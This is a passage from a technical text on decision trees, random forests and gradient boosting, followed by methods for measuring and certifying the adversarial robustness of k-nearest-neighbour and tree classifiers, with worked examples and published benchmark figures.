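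Larger trees have too many subtrees to compare one by one, so the algorithm repeatedly collapses the branch whose removal adds the least training error per leaf removed. This produces a nested sequence of trees, each best for some range of λ, and cross-validation chooses among them. However, in tests by van der Linden and colleagues on artificial data with many wrong labels, cross-validation left greedy trees far too large. Choosing the largest λ with nearly the best validation error gave smaller trees but lost accuracy on other data.

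### Where greedy search fails

In the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, four points lie at the corners of a unit square, and the two whose features differ have label 1. A split on either feature leaves one point of each class on each side, so the impurity stays at 0.50. But two levels of splits can classify all four points correctly.

With only two features, a program that splits regardless of gain will find this tree, since it can start with either feature. If 48 irrelevant features are added, the scores don't distinguish the two that matter. The program probably splits on an irrelevant feature, which halves the data, and the same problem recurs in each half.

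*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves how many more training points greedy splitting can require. It studies regression, where the target is a number, with d independent features that are equally likely to be −1 or +1. If the target is x₁x₂, which is XOR in this coding, greedy trees and random forests need a number of training points that grows exponentially with d, even without noise. The tree with the lowest training error of all trees needs only about log d.

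Any target in this setting is a sum of products of features. Their result also shows that greedy fitting fails unless the products can be ordered so that each brings in at most one new feature. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, because x₁ and x₂ have effects of their own that lead the search to x₃. Real data seldom have the perfect symmetry of XOR, but near-symmetry also increases the number of training points needed. If the example's first term shrinks to αx₁, that number grows at least as fast as 1/α², up to the exponential limit.

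An alternative is to search for the best tree as a whole. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of this problem is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time could be used to solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time solution.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, prove that finding small trees is hard by showing that it would solve vertex cover, an NP-hard problem. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the minimum number of nodes needed to touch every link in a network. Give each node a binary feature, and define a function that equals 1 exactly when the features equal to 1 are those of the two ends of a link. For a padded version of this function, the size of the smallest tree depends on that minimum number of nodes. The paper also shows that the problem stays NP-hard if the tree may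 be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor, such as two or a hundred, even if the algorithm can query the function at inputs of its choice.

### What exact solvers can do

NP-hardness describes how the worst-case running time grows, and an exact search can still be feasible for small trees. For a fixed depth d, the exact method that Zou and colleagues analyse takes time of order (pn)^d log n at worst. With n = 1,000 points and p = 10 features, (pn)^d is 10⁸ at depth two and 10²⁰ at depth five.

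Solvers avoid most of this work. Once the root split is fixed, the left and right subtrees are separate problems, and a solver can store each solution and reuse it if the same group of points comes up again. It can also skip many thresholds, because moving one training point across a split changes the lowest achievable number of errors by at most one. If the best tree with a certain threshold makes 50 errors and the solver already has a tree with 40, no threshold within ten training points of the first can give fewer than 40.

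*An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (Tu and Fan, 2026) tests a new solver on eleven data sets with up to 786,363 rows. The solver ran on each data set with and without a penalty on splits, which makes 22 problems at each tree depth, and had ten minutes for each problem. The table compares it with STreeD, the best earlier exact solver in the paper's tests. The training errors are averages over the eleven data sets without the penalty.

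| Maximum depth | CART training error | New solver's training error | Proved optimal by new solver | Proved optimal by STreeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.97% | 24.66% | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| 3 | 23.45% | 21.88% | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| 4 | 21.35% | 19.47% | 22 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| 5 | 19.28% | 17.06% | 19 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

"Optimal" here means the best among trees that split numerical features only at their deciles, the only thresholds Tu and Fan allowed. Exact search over all thresholds is typically practical only to depth three or four, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026). Even with restricted thresholds, adding one level can make optimality impractical to prove. On one data set in *Literati* (2026), STreeD proved a tree of depth five optimal in 337 seconds but had no proof for depth six after an hour.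 The depth-five tree had a training accuracy of 84.34%, compared with 83.28% for a CART tree built in a tenth of a second.

A compromise is to search thoroughly near the root and greedily near the leaves, where little is left to gain. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, report that this is over 100 times faster than exact search, with a negligible loss of performance. Zou and colleagues use a similar idea to fit trees of depth eight to as many as 60 million rows. The benefit varies widely between data sets. On the Avila data, which has 10,430 rows, test accuracy at depth eight rose from 74.87% with CART to 91.53%. On HIGGS, with 11 million rows, it rose from 69.40% to 70.05%, and fitting took nearly 22 hours instead of under four minutes. On 51 small data sets, the more thorough search overfitted at depth eight, raising training accuracy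 but lowering average test accuracy from 85.20% to 84.10%.

When the tree's size is tuned properly, that risk looks small. On the 109 data sets of van der Linden and colleagues, tuned optimal trees beat CART on test data by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points at depth limits of three, four and five. CART without a depth limit did marginally better than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. An exact solver is therefore most useful when the tree must be small enough for people to read. If only accuracy matters, a larger greedy tree is usually as good, and a forest is often better than either.

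### Leaves and the gap between training and true error

Training error understates true error because the algorithm chose the tree to suit the training points. The gap can be larger when there are more trees to choose from, and one can count them. With d binary features, trees with L leaves have at most 4^(L−1) shapes, d^(L−1) assignments of features to splits, and 2^L ways to label the leaves. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over n independent points is likely to stray from its expected value. Applying it to all these trees together shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree with L leaves satisfies

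true error ≤ training error + √( [(L − 1) ln(4d) + L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

For 10,000 points, 50 features and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.048 for a tree with 8 leaves and 0.17 for one with 100. Because the bound holds for all these trees at once, it applies whether a greedy or an exact search found the tree.

Numerical features allow infinitely many thresholds, so this count no longer works. The usual substitute is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, show that the VC dimension of trees of a given shape with L leaves and ℓ numerical features is at most of order L log(Lℓ). For a single split they find the exact value, which is six when there are ten features. They also use their results to prune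 trees, removing branches to lower a bound on the true error. This method needs no cross-validation and clearly outperformed cost-complexity pruning on 25 data sets.

These bounds are useless for a fully grown tree, which has nearly as many leaves as training points. The extra term is then so large that the bounds guarantee no better accuracy than guessing.

### When a single tree is consistent

For k-NN, consistency requires that k grows while k/n shrinks, and trees have two similar conditions. As the training set grows, the cell around a typical input must shrink, so that η hardly varies within it, and the number of training points in the cell must grow without limit, so that the vote is reliable. These two conditions are enough if the cells do not depend on the labels. For example, if we cut the unit square into 100 equal cells and have 10,000 evenly spread points, each cell holds about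 100 points. With a million points we could use 1,000 cells, each smaller than before but holding about 1,000 points.

CART does not guarantee either condition. It splits only where impurity falls the most, so a cell can stay wide along a feature that matters, as in XOR. It can also cut off a leaf with a single point, as it does with E. CART uses the same labels to choose a leaf's boundaries and to take the vote inside it. A search through thousands of thresholds will find some groups that are pure by chance, and the votes in those groups are misleading.

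"Honest" trees avoid the last problem by using one part of the data to choose the splits and another to label the leaves. *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) proves that these trees, and forests of them, are consistent under general conditions on the splits. Dividing the data this way leaves fewer points for each task.

### Instability and averaging

A small change in the data can produce a very different tree. In the earlier example of ten points, five of each class, two features might each offer a split into 4/1 and 1/4 but misplace different points. Both splits then have an impurity of 0.32. Deleting a point that only the first feature misplaces lowers that feature's impurity to 0.18 and raises the second's to 0.34, so the first becomes the root. Deleting a point that only the second misplaces makes the second the root instead. All later splits depend on the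 root, so deleting a single point can change the whole tree.

Resampling the training data shows this instability. A bootstrap sample draws n points from the n training points with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all. In the eight-point data, E is missing from a sample with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34%. Without E, the split at x₁ = 4.5 is enough to separate the other seven points by class, and the strip above C and D changes from label 1 to label 0. About a third of the resampled trees therefore label that entire strip differently from the rest.

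Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, fits one tree to each of B bootstrap samples and averages their outputs. To see what this achieves, suppose that each tree's output at some input has variance σ², and that any two trees' outputs have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, divided by B²:

[Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²] / B² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

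With ρ = 0.3 and B = 100, this is 0.3σ² + 0.007σ² = 0.307σ². Averaging removes about 69% of the variance, but a thousand more trees would remove little more, because nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the correlation between the trees.

Random forests, which Breiman introduced in 2001, also reduce ρ. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features, for example a third of them. If one feature is much stronger than the others, nearly all bagged trees split on it first, whereas trees in a random forest often have to start with another feature. Lowering ρ to 0.1 would reduce the variance to 0.109σ² if σ² stayed the same. In practice σ² usually changes somewhat, and very small subsets produce poor individual trees, so the subset size is worth tuning. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the trees share, so forests fail on XOR, as single greedy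 trees do.

Bagging does not automatically remove a stray point either. E is present in 66% of the bootstrap samples, and each fully grown tree from those samples gives label 1 at E's position, so the forest does too. If each tree used a random quarter of the points, E would be absent from three quarters of the trees, and the forest would normally not give label 1 there. Using smaller samples has much the same effect as using a larger k in k-NN.

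### Out-of-bag error

Since a typical training point is used to train most of the trees, the training error of a forest of fully grown trees is close to zero and of little use for estimating its error on new data. Bagging provides a convenient alternative, the out-of-bag error. In a large data set, each bootstrap sample omits any given point with probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The out-of-bag error is the share of training points that are misclassified when only the trees that omitted a point vote on its label.

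Suppose a forest on the eight points has five trees, three of which were trained on samples that include E. At E's position those three predict 1 and the other two predict 0. The full vote is 3 to 2 for label 1, so E counts as correct in the training error. The out-of-bag vote is 2 to 0 for label 0, so E counts as an error.

The out-of-bag estimate takes almost no extra computation, because the trees already exist. It is slightly pessimistic for small forests, since only about 37 of every 100 trees vote on each point. With ρ = 0.3, the variance formula gives 0.319σ² for 37 trees, compared with 0.307σ² for 100. Like cross-validation, the estimate becomes too optimistic if the user tries many settings and reports the best score. It is also unreliable when the data contain near-copies. If a data set contains ten payments from one customer, a tree trained without one of them has probably used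 some of the others, so the out-of-bag error is a poor guide to the error on new customers.

### What theory guarantees for forests

Scornet, Biau and Vert (2015), in *Consistency of Random Forests*, proved the first consistency result for forests that choose their splits as Breiman's do. Their target is a number equal to a sum of continuous functions, one for each feature, plus Gaussian noise. The features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each tree uses a of the n training points, drawn without replacement, and has t leaves. The mean squared error of the forest tends to zero if a and t both grow without limit and

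t(log a)⁹/a → 0.

The average leaf must therefore hold many more than (log a)⁹ points. For a million points, (log a)⁹ is about 18 billion, so the theorem holds only in the limit and gives no guidance for real sample sizes. If the noise is bounded, the threshold falls to log a. The same argument proves that a single CART tree is consistent, so the theorem does not explain why forests do better than trees.

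A second theorem covers fully grown trees, which are closer to common practice. It requires each tree to use a vanishing share of the data, with a log n/n → 0. This fits the example of E, since with one point per leaf, many different labels can contribute to a prediction only if the samples are small. The theorem also assumes that the labels have a vanishing influence on which points share a leaf. Scornet and colleagues say they do not know whether this assumption holds in general.

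Neither theorem applies directly to classification, because labels of 0 and 1 do not have Gaussian noise. Both also exclude interactions such as XOR. Later work replaces the assumption of a sum of separate functions with sufficient impurity decrease, a condition introduced in *Asymptotic Properties of High-Dimensional Random Forests* (2020). It requires that in every cell some split removes at least a fixed share of the target's remaining variation. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (Mazumder and Wang, 2023) gives a sharper error bound for single trees under this condition and shows that many sums of separate functions satisfy it. XOR still fails the condition, because no first split reduces the target's variation.

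*Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (Vu and Watson, 2026) goes further. It allows outcomes between 0 and 1 with any form of noise, which includes class labels, but the target must belong to a restricted class, roughly the functions obtained by averaging another function over the cells of many random trees. For N training points, the squared error of a greedy forest falls as N^(−s/(s+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, where a larger s means a smoother target. No method has a better rate over the same class of targets. The result carries over to classifiers because a forest that estimates η with a mean squared error of e has a classification error of at most R* + 2√e. This result too assumes that a limited number of greedy splits always captures a fixed share of the main structure that remains. A user cannot check this directly, so the out-of-bag error is still more useful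 evidence about a particular forest.

### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, and each one corrects the sum of those before it. For squared error, the algorithm starts from a constant prediction, such as the average label. It then computes the residuals, which are the labels minus the current predictions, and fits a small regression tree to them. It multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate η_b, adds the result to the predictions, and repeats with the new residuals. With a low learning rate, each tree makes only a small correction.

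With η_b = 0.5 and one split per tree, the algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for all eight points, so the residuals are −0.5 for A to D and +0.5 for E to H. The best first split is x₁ ≤ 4.5. The average residual is −0.3 on the left and +0.5 on the right, and the algorithm adds half of each average to the predictions on that side. E now has the largest residual, 0.65, and the best second split is x₂ ≤ 3.5, which isolates E.

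| | A to D | E | F to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the first tree | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| After the second tree | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, two trees are enough to fit all eight labels, including the stray one. Boosting concentrates on the points it still gets wrong, and some of those have wrong or atypical labels. For classification, most packages add up the trees' scores, convert the total to a probability, and use the label minus that probability as the residual. Both kinds of residual come from the gradient of a measure of error, so the method is called gradient boosting.

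Adding trees to a forest makes its average steadier, whereas adding trees to a boosted model keeps lowering its training error and can eventually raise its true error. The number of trees in a boosted model therefore needs tuning, along with the learning rate and the depth. Depth also limits which patterns the model can express. A sum of trees with one split each is a sum of functions of single features, so it cannot represent XOR however many trees it has.

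A common way to choose the number of trees is to add them until the error on a validation set stops falling. As with the choice of k, the final error estimate then needs separate points. Out-of-bag error is not a substitute for held-out points because each tree fits residuals that depend on all the earlier trees. Even a tree fitted without a given training point is therefore usually influenced by that point's label.

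## Measuring how small a change flips a nearest-neighbour prediction

The robustness radius of a k-NN prediction is the smallest distance an attacker has to move the input to change its label. Cross-validation estimates how often the classifier is wrong, but it doesn't measure this distance. A program can compute the radius exactly for 1-NN, but the exact computation is usually too slow for larger k, so in practice people look for upper and lower bounds.

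The robustness radius of 1-NN at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest Voronoi cell whose training point has a label other than the predicted one. Under ℓ2 distance, each cell is a polyhedron, because the inputs closer to one training point than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

### The distance to one boundary

Take an input x, a training point a of the class that 1-NN predicts at x, and a training point b of another class. After an attacker adds a change δ, the input is at least as close to b as to a if

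‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖².

Expanding both sides cancels ‖δ‖² and leaves

2δ·(b − a) ≥ ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖².

For a change of a given length, the left side is largest when δ points in the direction from a to b, and it then equals 2‖δ‖‖a − b‖. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

With a = (0, 0), b = (4, 0) and x = (1, 1), this distance is (10 − 2)/8 = 1.00. This is correct because the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 2, which is one unit to the right of x.

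A second formula works for any distance d that obeys the triangle inequality. A move of size t takes the input at most t farther from a and brings it at most t closer to b. The input therefore stays closer to a as long as t is less than

(d(x, b) − d(x, a)) / 2.

In the example this is (3.16 − 1.41)/2 = 0.87. With a full training set, a is the nearest point of the predicted class, b is the nearest point of any other class, and half the gap between their distances is a certificate for 1-NN. Touza proves a version for learned distances, in which the safe move is smaller if the distance function can change quickly from place to place. The safe move also shrinks if the training points can move too, for instance because of measurement error. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, 2026) shows that the safe move is then a quarter of the gap, 0.44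 here, and that no larger fraction is safe in general.

The exact distance equals the half gap multiplied by (‖x − a‖ + ‖x − b‖)/‖a − b‖. This factor is 1 if x lies on the segment between a and b, and grows as x moves away from the segment. The next table compares both quantities with an obvious attack, which moves x straight towards b until the label changes.

| Input x | Half gap | Exact distance | Straight line towards b |
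|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| (1, 10) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.48 |

All three inputs are equally easy to flip, but the straight-line attack makes the last one look more than three times as robust as the first. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that earlier work assumed the smallest change always lies on such a line, and that the resulting error has no upper limit.

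### The exact attack on 1-NN

To make b the nearest neighbour, the attacker must satisfy the inequality above for every training point a of the predicted class. Each inequality is linear in δ, so finding the shortest δ that satisfies them all is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. The exact attack solves one such program for each training point of another class and keeps the shortest δ. If δ is measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ1, the programs become linear. Yang and colleagues call this a region-based attack and also apply it to trees.

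Solving every program separately takes far too long on a large data set. The input (2, 1) in the eight-point data set shows how to avoid most of the work. An input in E's cell must satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5 (at least as close to E as to C) and
x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1 (at least as close to E as to D).

Each of these boundaries is 1.41 away from (2, 1), so E's cell is at least that far away. Adding the two inequalities shows that x₂ ≥ 3 everywhere in the cell, so the cell is in fact at least 2 away. It has a corner at (2, 3), so its distance is exactly 2. The cells of F, G and H are all at least 2.5 away, so the robustness radius is 2.

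Any weighted sum of the inequalities with nonnegative weights gives a valid lower bound in this way, and the best weights give the exact distance. The problem of finding those weights is called the dual of the original program. Every solution to the original program is a working attack. The lower bound from any choice of nonnegative weights is a certificate for that cell, and the smallest of these bounds over all other-class cells is a certificate for the input.

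Wang, Liu and colleagues use the dual to solve each program faster and to avoid solving most of them. In a sample of programs for MNIST, each had about 7,600 inequalities, but only about 50 on average had a positive weight in the solution, so the solver starts with all weights at zero and adjusts one at a time. Once the search has found an attack of some size, it can skip any cell with a lower bound above that size. An MNIST test image has about 54,000 training images of other classes. By sorting these by distance and skipping cells in this way, the search had to solve only 2.53 programs on average.

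They then compared the exact answer with faster methods on 100 correctly classified MNIST images.

| Method | Average ℓ2 size | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from single boundaries | 1.370 | 102 s |
| Exact | 1.491 | 178 s |
| Cell of the nearest other-class point only | 1.530 | 44 s |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed 1-NN | 1.616 | 164 s |
| Straight line towards a nearby other-class point | 1.851 | 145 s |
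| Straight line towards the mean of another class | 4.561 | 41 s |

Solving one optimization problem, for the nearest point of another class, gets within 3% of the exact answer in a quarter of the time. Searching the ten nearest such points gave the exact average to three decimals. Moving the input towards the mean of another class overstates 1-NN's robustness by a factor of three.

An exact method also gives exact robust accuracy, which no future attack can lower. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, the accuracy of 1-NN fell from 96.59% to 72.94% on MNIST, and from 76.53% to 21.75% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

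All this depends on choosing the neighbours by ℓ2 distance. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the smallest change that flips a prediction is NP-hard if ℓ1 distance is used both to choose the neighbours and to measure the change. It is also NP-hard for yes-or-no features if the distance is the number of features that differ. For 1-NN, general-purpose solvers still took less than two minutes on data sets with thousands of points and hundreds of features. In one example, flipping 13 of 784 black-or-white pixels changed the prediction from 4 to 9.

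### Why more neighbours make it harder

For larger k, the label depends on which k training points are nearest, so each region corresponds to a set of k points. With n training points, there are up to "n choose k" regions, each with up to k(n − k) sides. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, that means about 8 trillion possible regions with up to 4,975 sides each. Many of these regions are empty, but a program has to check which ones.

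In the eight-point data set, 3-NN has a robustness radius of 2.55 at (1, 3), the position of C. The prediction changes to label 1 when two of the three nearest points have that label. The smallest change that achieves this makes D, E and H the three nearest. The closest input where this happens is (3.5, 3.5), which is equally far from H, B and C. Finding it requires choosing the right two points of label 1 and the right point of label 0 to include among the three. The number of such combinations grows rapidly with k.

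Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest ℓ2 change that flips a k-nearest-neighbour prediction can be computed exactly in n^O(k) time. The exponent is at most proportional to k, so the time is polynomial for any fixed k. They also show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can remove k from the exponent.

### Faster searches for larger k

The simplest shortcut is to search only some of the regions. The approximate attack of Yang and colleagues takes the 50 training points closest to the input that have a different label and solves the program only for the regions that contain them. On 1-NN, the average perturbation it found was the same size as the exact attack's on five of nine data sets and at most about 4% larger on the others.

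It can do much worse for larger k, because the closest region with another label may contain no training point at all. For 3-NN at (1, 3), the region with D, E and H as nearest neighbours is empty of training points, so the attack never looks at it. F, G and H all lie in one region, whose nearest input is 4.51 away. The attack would return that instead of 2.55, even though it has searched around every point with label 1. (The region that contains E has label 0 under 3-NN, so the program needs to check the label of each region and not assume that it matches the training point inside.)

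*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that instead searches outwards from the input. It starts with the region that contains the input and queues that region's sides by their distance from the input. It then repeatedly takes the nearest side from the queue, crosses into the region beyond, and adds that region's sides to the queue. When the nearest side leads to a region with a different label, the distance to that side is the exact robustness radius. If the search runs out of time, the distance to the last side taken from the queue is a lower bound on that radius.

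On data sets of realistic size, finding all the sides of a region takes too long. The practical version considers only the sides that involve training points close to the region's k neighbours. It therefore loses both guarantees but still returns valid adversarial examples. On seven data sets, it reduced the average change by 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7 relative to the best competing attack. It was sometimes ten times slower. The reduction was greatest where the classes overlapped, because small regions of the wrong class then lie close to the input and other searches tend to miss them.

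A gradient attack avoids listing regions. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) describes one that replaces the vote with a smooth penalty. The attack selects a few training points near the input, some from the predicted class and some from another, and sets a threshold at the distance of the k-th neighbour. The penalty rises when an other-class point is outside the threshold or a same-class point is inside it. Another term penalises the size of the change. Gradient descent lowers the total, while the program regularly updates the threshold and the selected points and checks the real k-NN label.

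They tested it on MNIST images of 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each digit and all 784 pixels.

| k | Approximate region attack | Time | Gradient attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 | 2 hours | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.986 | 11 hours | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.247 | 44 hours | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

The exact attack on 1-NN also gave 2.475, so the gradient attack overstated the radius by 11% for 1-NN. For larger k, the gradient attack was faster and slightly better than the region attack. It also works when k-NN uses the features of a neural network, where the regions no longer have flat sides in the original input space. But it gives no lower bound, so a user cannot tell how far its result is from the smallest possible change.

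### Certificates for larger k

The half-gap argument extends to k-NN. If the input moves by less than half the gap between its distances to the k-th and (k + 1)-th neighbours, the set of neighbours stays the same, and so does the label. This is often a poor certificate, because the set can change without affecting the vote. At (1, 3), the third and fourth neighbours are A and D, both 2 away, so the gap is zero, but swapping them doesn't change the vote because both have label 0.

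Comparing the classes directly is better. With two classes, 3-NN predicts the class whose second-nearest point is closer. At (1, 3), the second-nearest point with label 0 is 2 away and the second-nearest with label 1 is 5 away, so any move of less than 1.5 leaves the prediction unchanged.

Wang, Liu and colleagues get a tighter bound from the distances to individual boundaries. Let m = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes needed to win. For each other-class point b, they compute the distance from the input to the boundary between b and every same-class point, and take the m-th largest. The attacker must move the input at least that far for b to be one of the winning votes, because at most m − 1 same-class points can then be closer than b. The attacker needs m such votes, so the m-th smallest of these values is a certificate for the input. For 3-NN at (1, 3), the values are 0 for E, 2.5 for H, 3.47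 for F and 4.12 for G. The second smallest is 2.5, just below the true radius of 2.55. The computation doesn't require solving any programs and takes about the same time for every k.

Another approach, abstract interpretation, comes from program analysis and runs the classifier once on the whole set of permitted inputs instead of on one input at a time. *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella, 2024) applies it to k-NN. The method calculates bounds on the distances to the training points and returns every label that could win within those bounds. The prediction is certified if the method returns only one label, but the input may still be robust if it returns several, because it can include labels that never occur.

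The example with a = (0, 0) and b = (4, 0) shows how that happens. Suppose both features of x = (1, 1) can change by up to 0.9. The squared distance to a is then at most 7.22, and the squared distance to b is at least 4.42. These ranges overlap, so interval bounds cannot rule out b as the nearest neighbour. However, the two extremes occur at different inputs, and x₁ can rise only to 1.9, which is short of the boundary at x₁ = 2. Simple intervals certify changes of up to 0.67 here, while the true ℓ∞ radius is 1. The method can also use zonotopes, shapes that represent how quantities vary together and so exclude some of these impossible combinations.

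Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) remove the remaining uncertainty in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*. Their method divides up the permitted region and uses a graph showing which training points can be closer than others to find exactly which labels occur there. Repeating the test with regions of different sizes would locate the radius at which the prediction first changes. Shakeel (2025), in a thesis of nearly the same title, reports certifying over 90% of samples on standard data sets. That percentage depends heavily on the size of the permitted change, so it is weak evidence about the robustness of k-NN in general.

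### How weak attacks flattered k-NN

Yang and colleagues compared the region attack with three older attacks on nine two-class data sets. One of the older attacks is a black-box attack. Another, the direct attack, moves the input towards the nearest point of the other class, or towards the centre of the k nearest such points. The third uses gradients on a smoothed k-NN. It was usually the weakest and is not included in the selection of results here. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1, reduced the images to 25 features, and drew 100 correctly classified inputs from each data set. They scored each attack by the average ℓ∞ size of the change, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

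| Data set | 1-NN, direct | 1-NN, black-box | 1-NN, exact | 3-NN, direct | 3-NN, approximate region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.442 | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.719 | 0.278 |
| Covtype | 0.130 | 0.199 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.108 |
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.078 |
| Fourclass | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| MNIST, 1 v 7 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.070 | 0.221 | 0.097 |

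On the Australian credit data, the direct attack made 1-NN look almost three times as robust as it was. Even the best of the older attacks overstated the average radius by at least 21% on every data set, and by more than half on seven of the nine. (The MNIST figures refer to the 25 derived features, so they are not comparable with changes to pixels.)

Failed transfer attacks also made nearest neighbours look more robust than they are. Papernot and colleagues had found k-NN comparatively resistant to adversarial examples made for other models, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri confirmed in 2018 that attacks built on other kinds of classifier did not succeed against nearest neighbours. But such a test only shows that the direction that fools a neural network does not lead to a nearby k-NN boundary, and another direction may. The thin sheet of data that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe may explain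 why the attacks fail to transfer. Voronoi cells are long in the directions that leave the sheet, so an attack that pushes an image off it can fool a network and still stay inside the same cell.

Weak attacks can also make a larger k look safer than it is. On artificial data from overlapping bell-shaped classes, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the average change GeoAdEx needed to flip a prediction was 0.043 at both k = 3 and k = 7, while the average for the approximate region attack rose from 0.114 to 0.220. However, GeoAdEx's average rose on Covtype, from 0.145 to 0.215, so some of the benefit of a larger k may be real there.

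The certificates also do not show whether 9-NN is more robust than 1-NN. For MNIST images of 0 and 8, Wang, Liu and colleagues placed the average radius between 2.27 and 2.49 for 1-NN, and between 2.18 and 3.79 for 9-NN. Because the second range contains the first, 9-NN could be much more robust than 1-NN or slightly less robust.

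## Measuring how small a change flips a tree or forest prediction

The robustness radius of a single decision tree is easy to compute exactly, even when the tree is large. For a forest or a boosted model, computing it is NP-hard, because the label depends on all the trees together, and a change that flips one tree's prediction may make it impossible to flip another's. As with k-NN for larger k, people therefore combine exact searches with attacks and certificates.

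### One tree

Each test on the path to a leaf sets an upper or lower bound on one feature, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes. The box may extend without limit in some directions.

Suppose a tree first splits at x₁ = 0.5 and then splits the left side at x₂ = 0.3. The lower-left box has label 0, and the other two boxes have label 1. The input (0.45, 0.10) lies in the lower-left box. To move it into another box, we only need to shift each feature that is outside that box's range just far enough to reach it.

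| Box with label 1 | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The ℓ∞ robustness radius is the smaller of the two sizes, 0.05. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii are also 0.05, because only one feature has to change. The three radii would differ if label 1 applied only where x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3. Both features would then have to change, and the radius would be 0.20 under ℓ∞, 0.21 under ℓ2 and 0.25 under ℓ1.

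The same calculation works for any tree, by finding the smallest distance to a box with another label. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a version that takes time proportional to the number of nodes. It does a fixed amount of work at each node because a split changes the box along only one feature. By contrast, the exact attack on 1-NN has to solve quadratic programs.

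Computing exact robust accuracy for a single tree therefore takes little computation. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) reports it for Cod-RNA, a public data set of RNA sequences, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker could change one feature by up to 0.07.

| Tree depth | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on unlucky neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
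| 3 | 77.4% | 68.3% | 63.8% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| 7 | 80.4% | 57.5% | 47.4% |

The most accurate of these trees is the least robust, so accuracy is a poor guide to which tree to use against an attacker. For the last column, the test replaced each input with the least favourable of up to 100 random neighbours, each within 0.01 of it in every feature. Robust accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points. This test is deliberately pessimistic, but ordinary random shifts also change the result. For a forest of seven trees on the Diabetes data, randomly shifting the test inputs by up to 0.04 gave robust accuracies between 63.0% and 70.1%, and accuracies between 68.8% and 72.7%. An exact method removes the uncertainty about the attack, but the result still depends on the choice of test inputs.

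### Why many trees are harder

An ensemble's output depends on one leaf from each tree, and the input must lie in the boxes of all those leaves. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because their boxes do not overlap, but there are far too many to check one by one.

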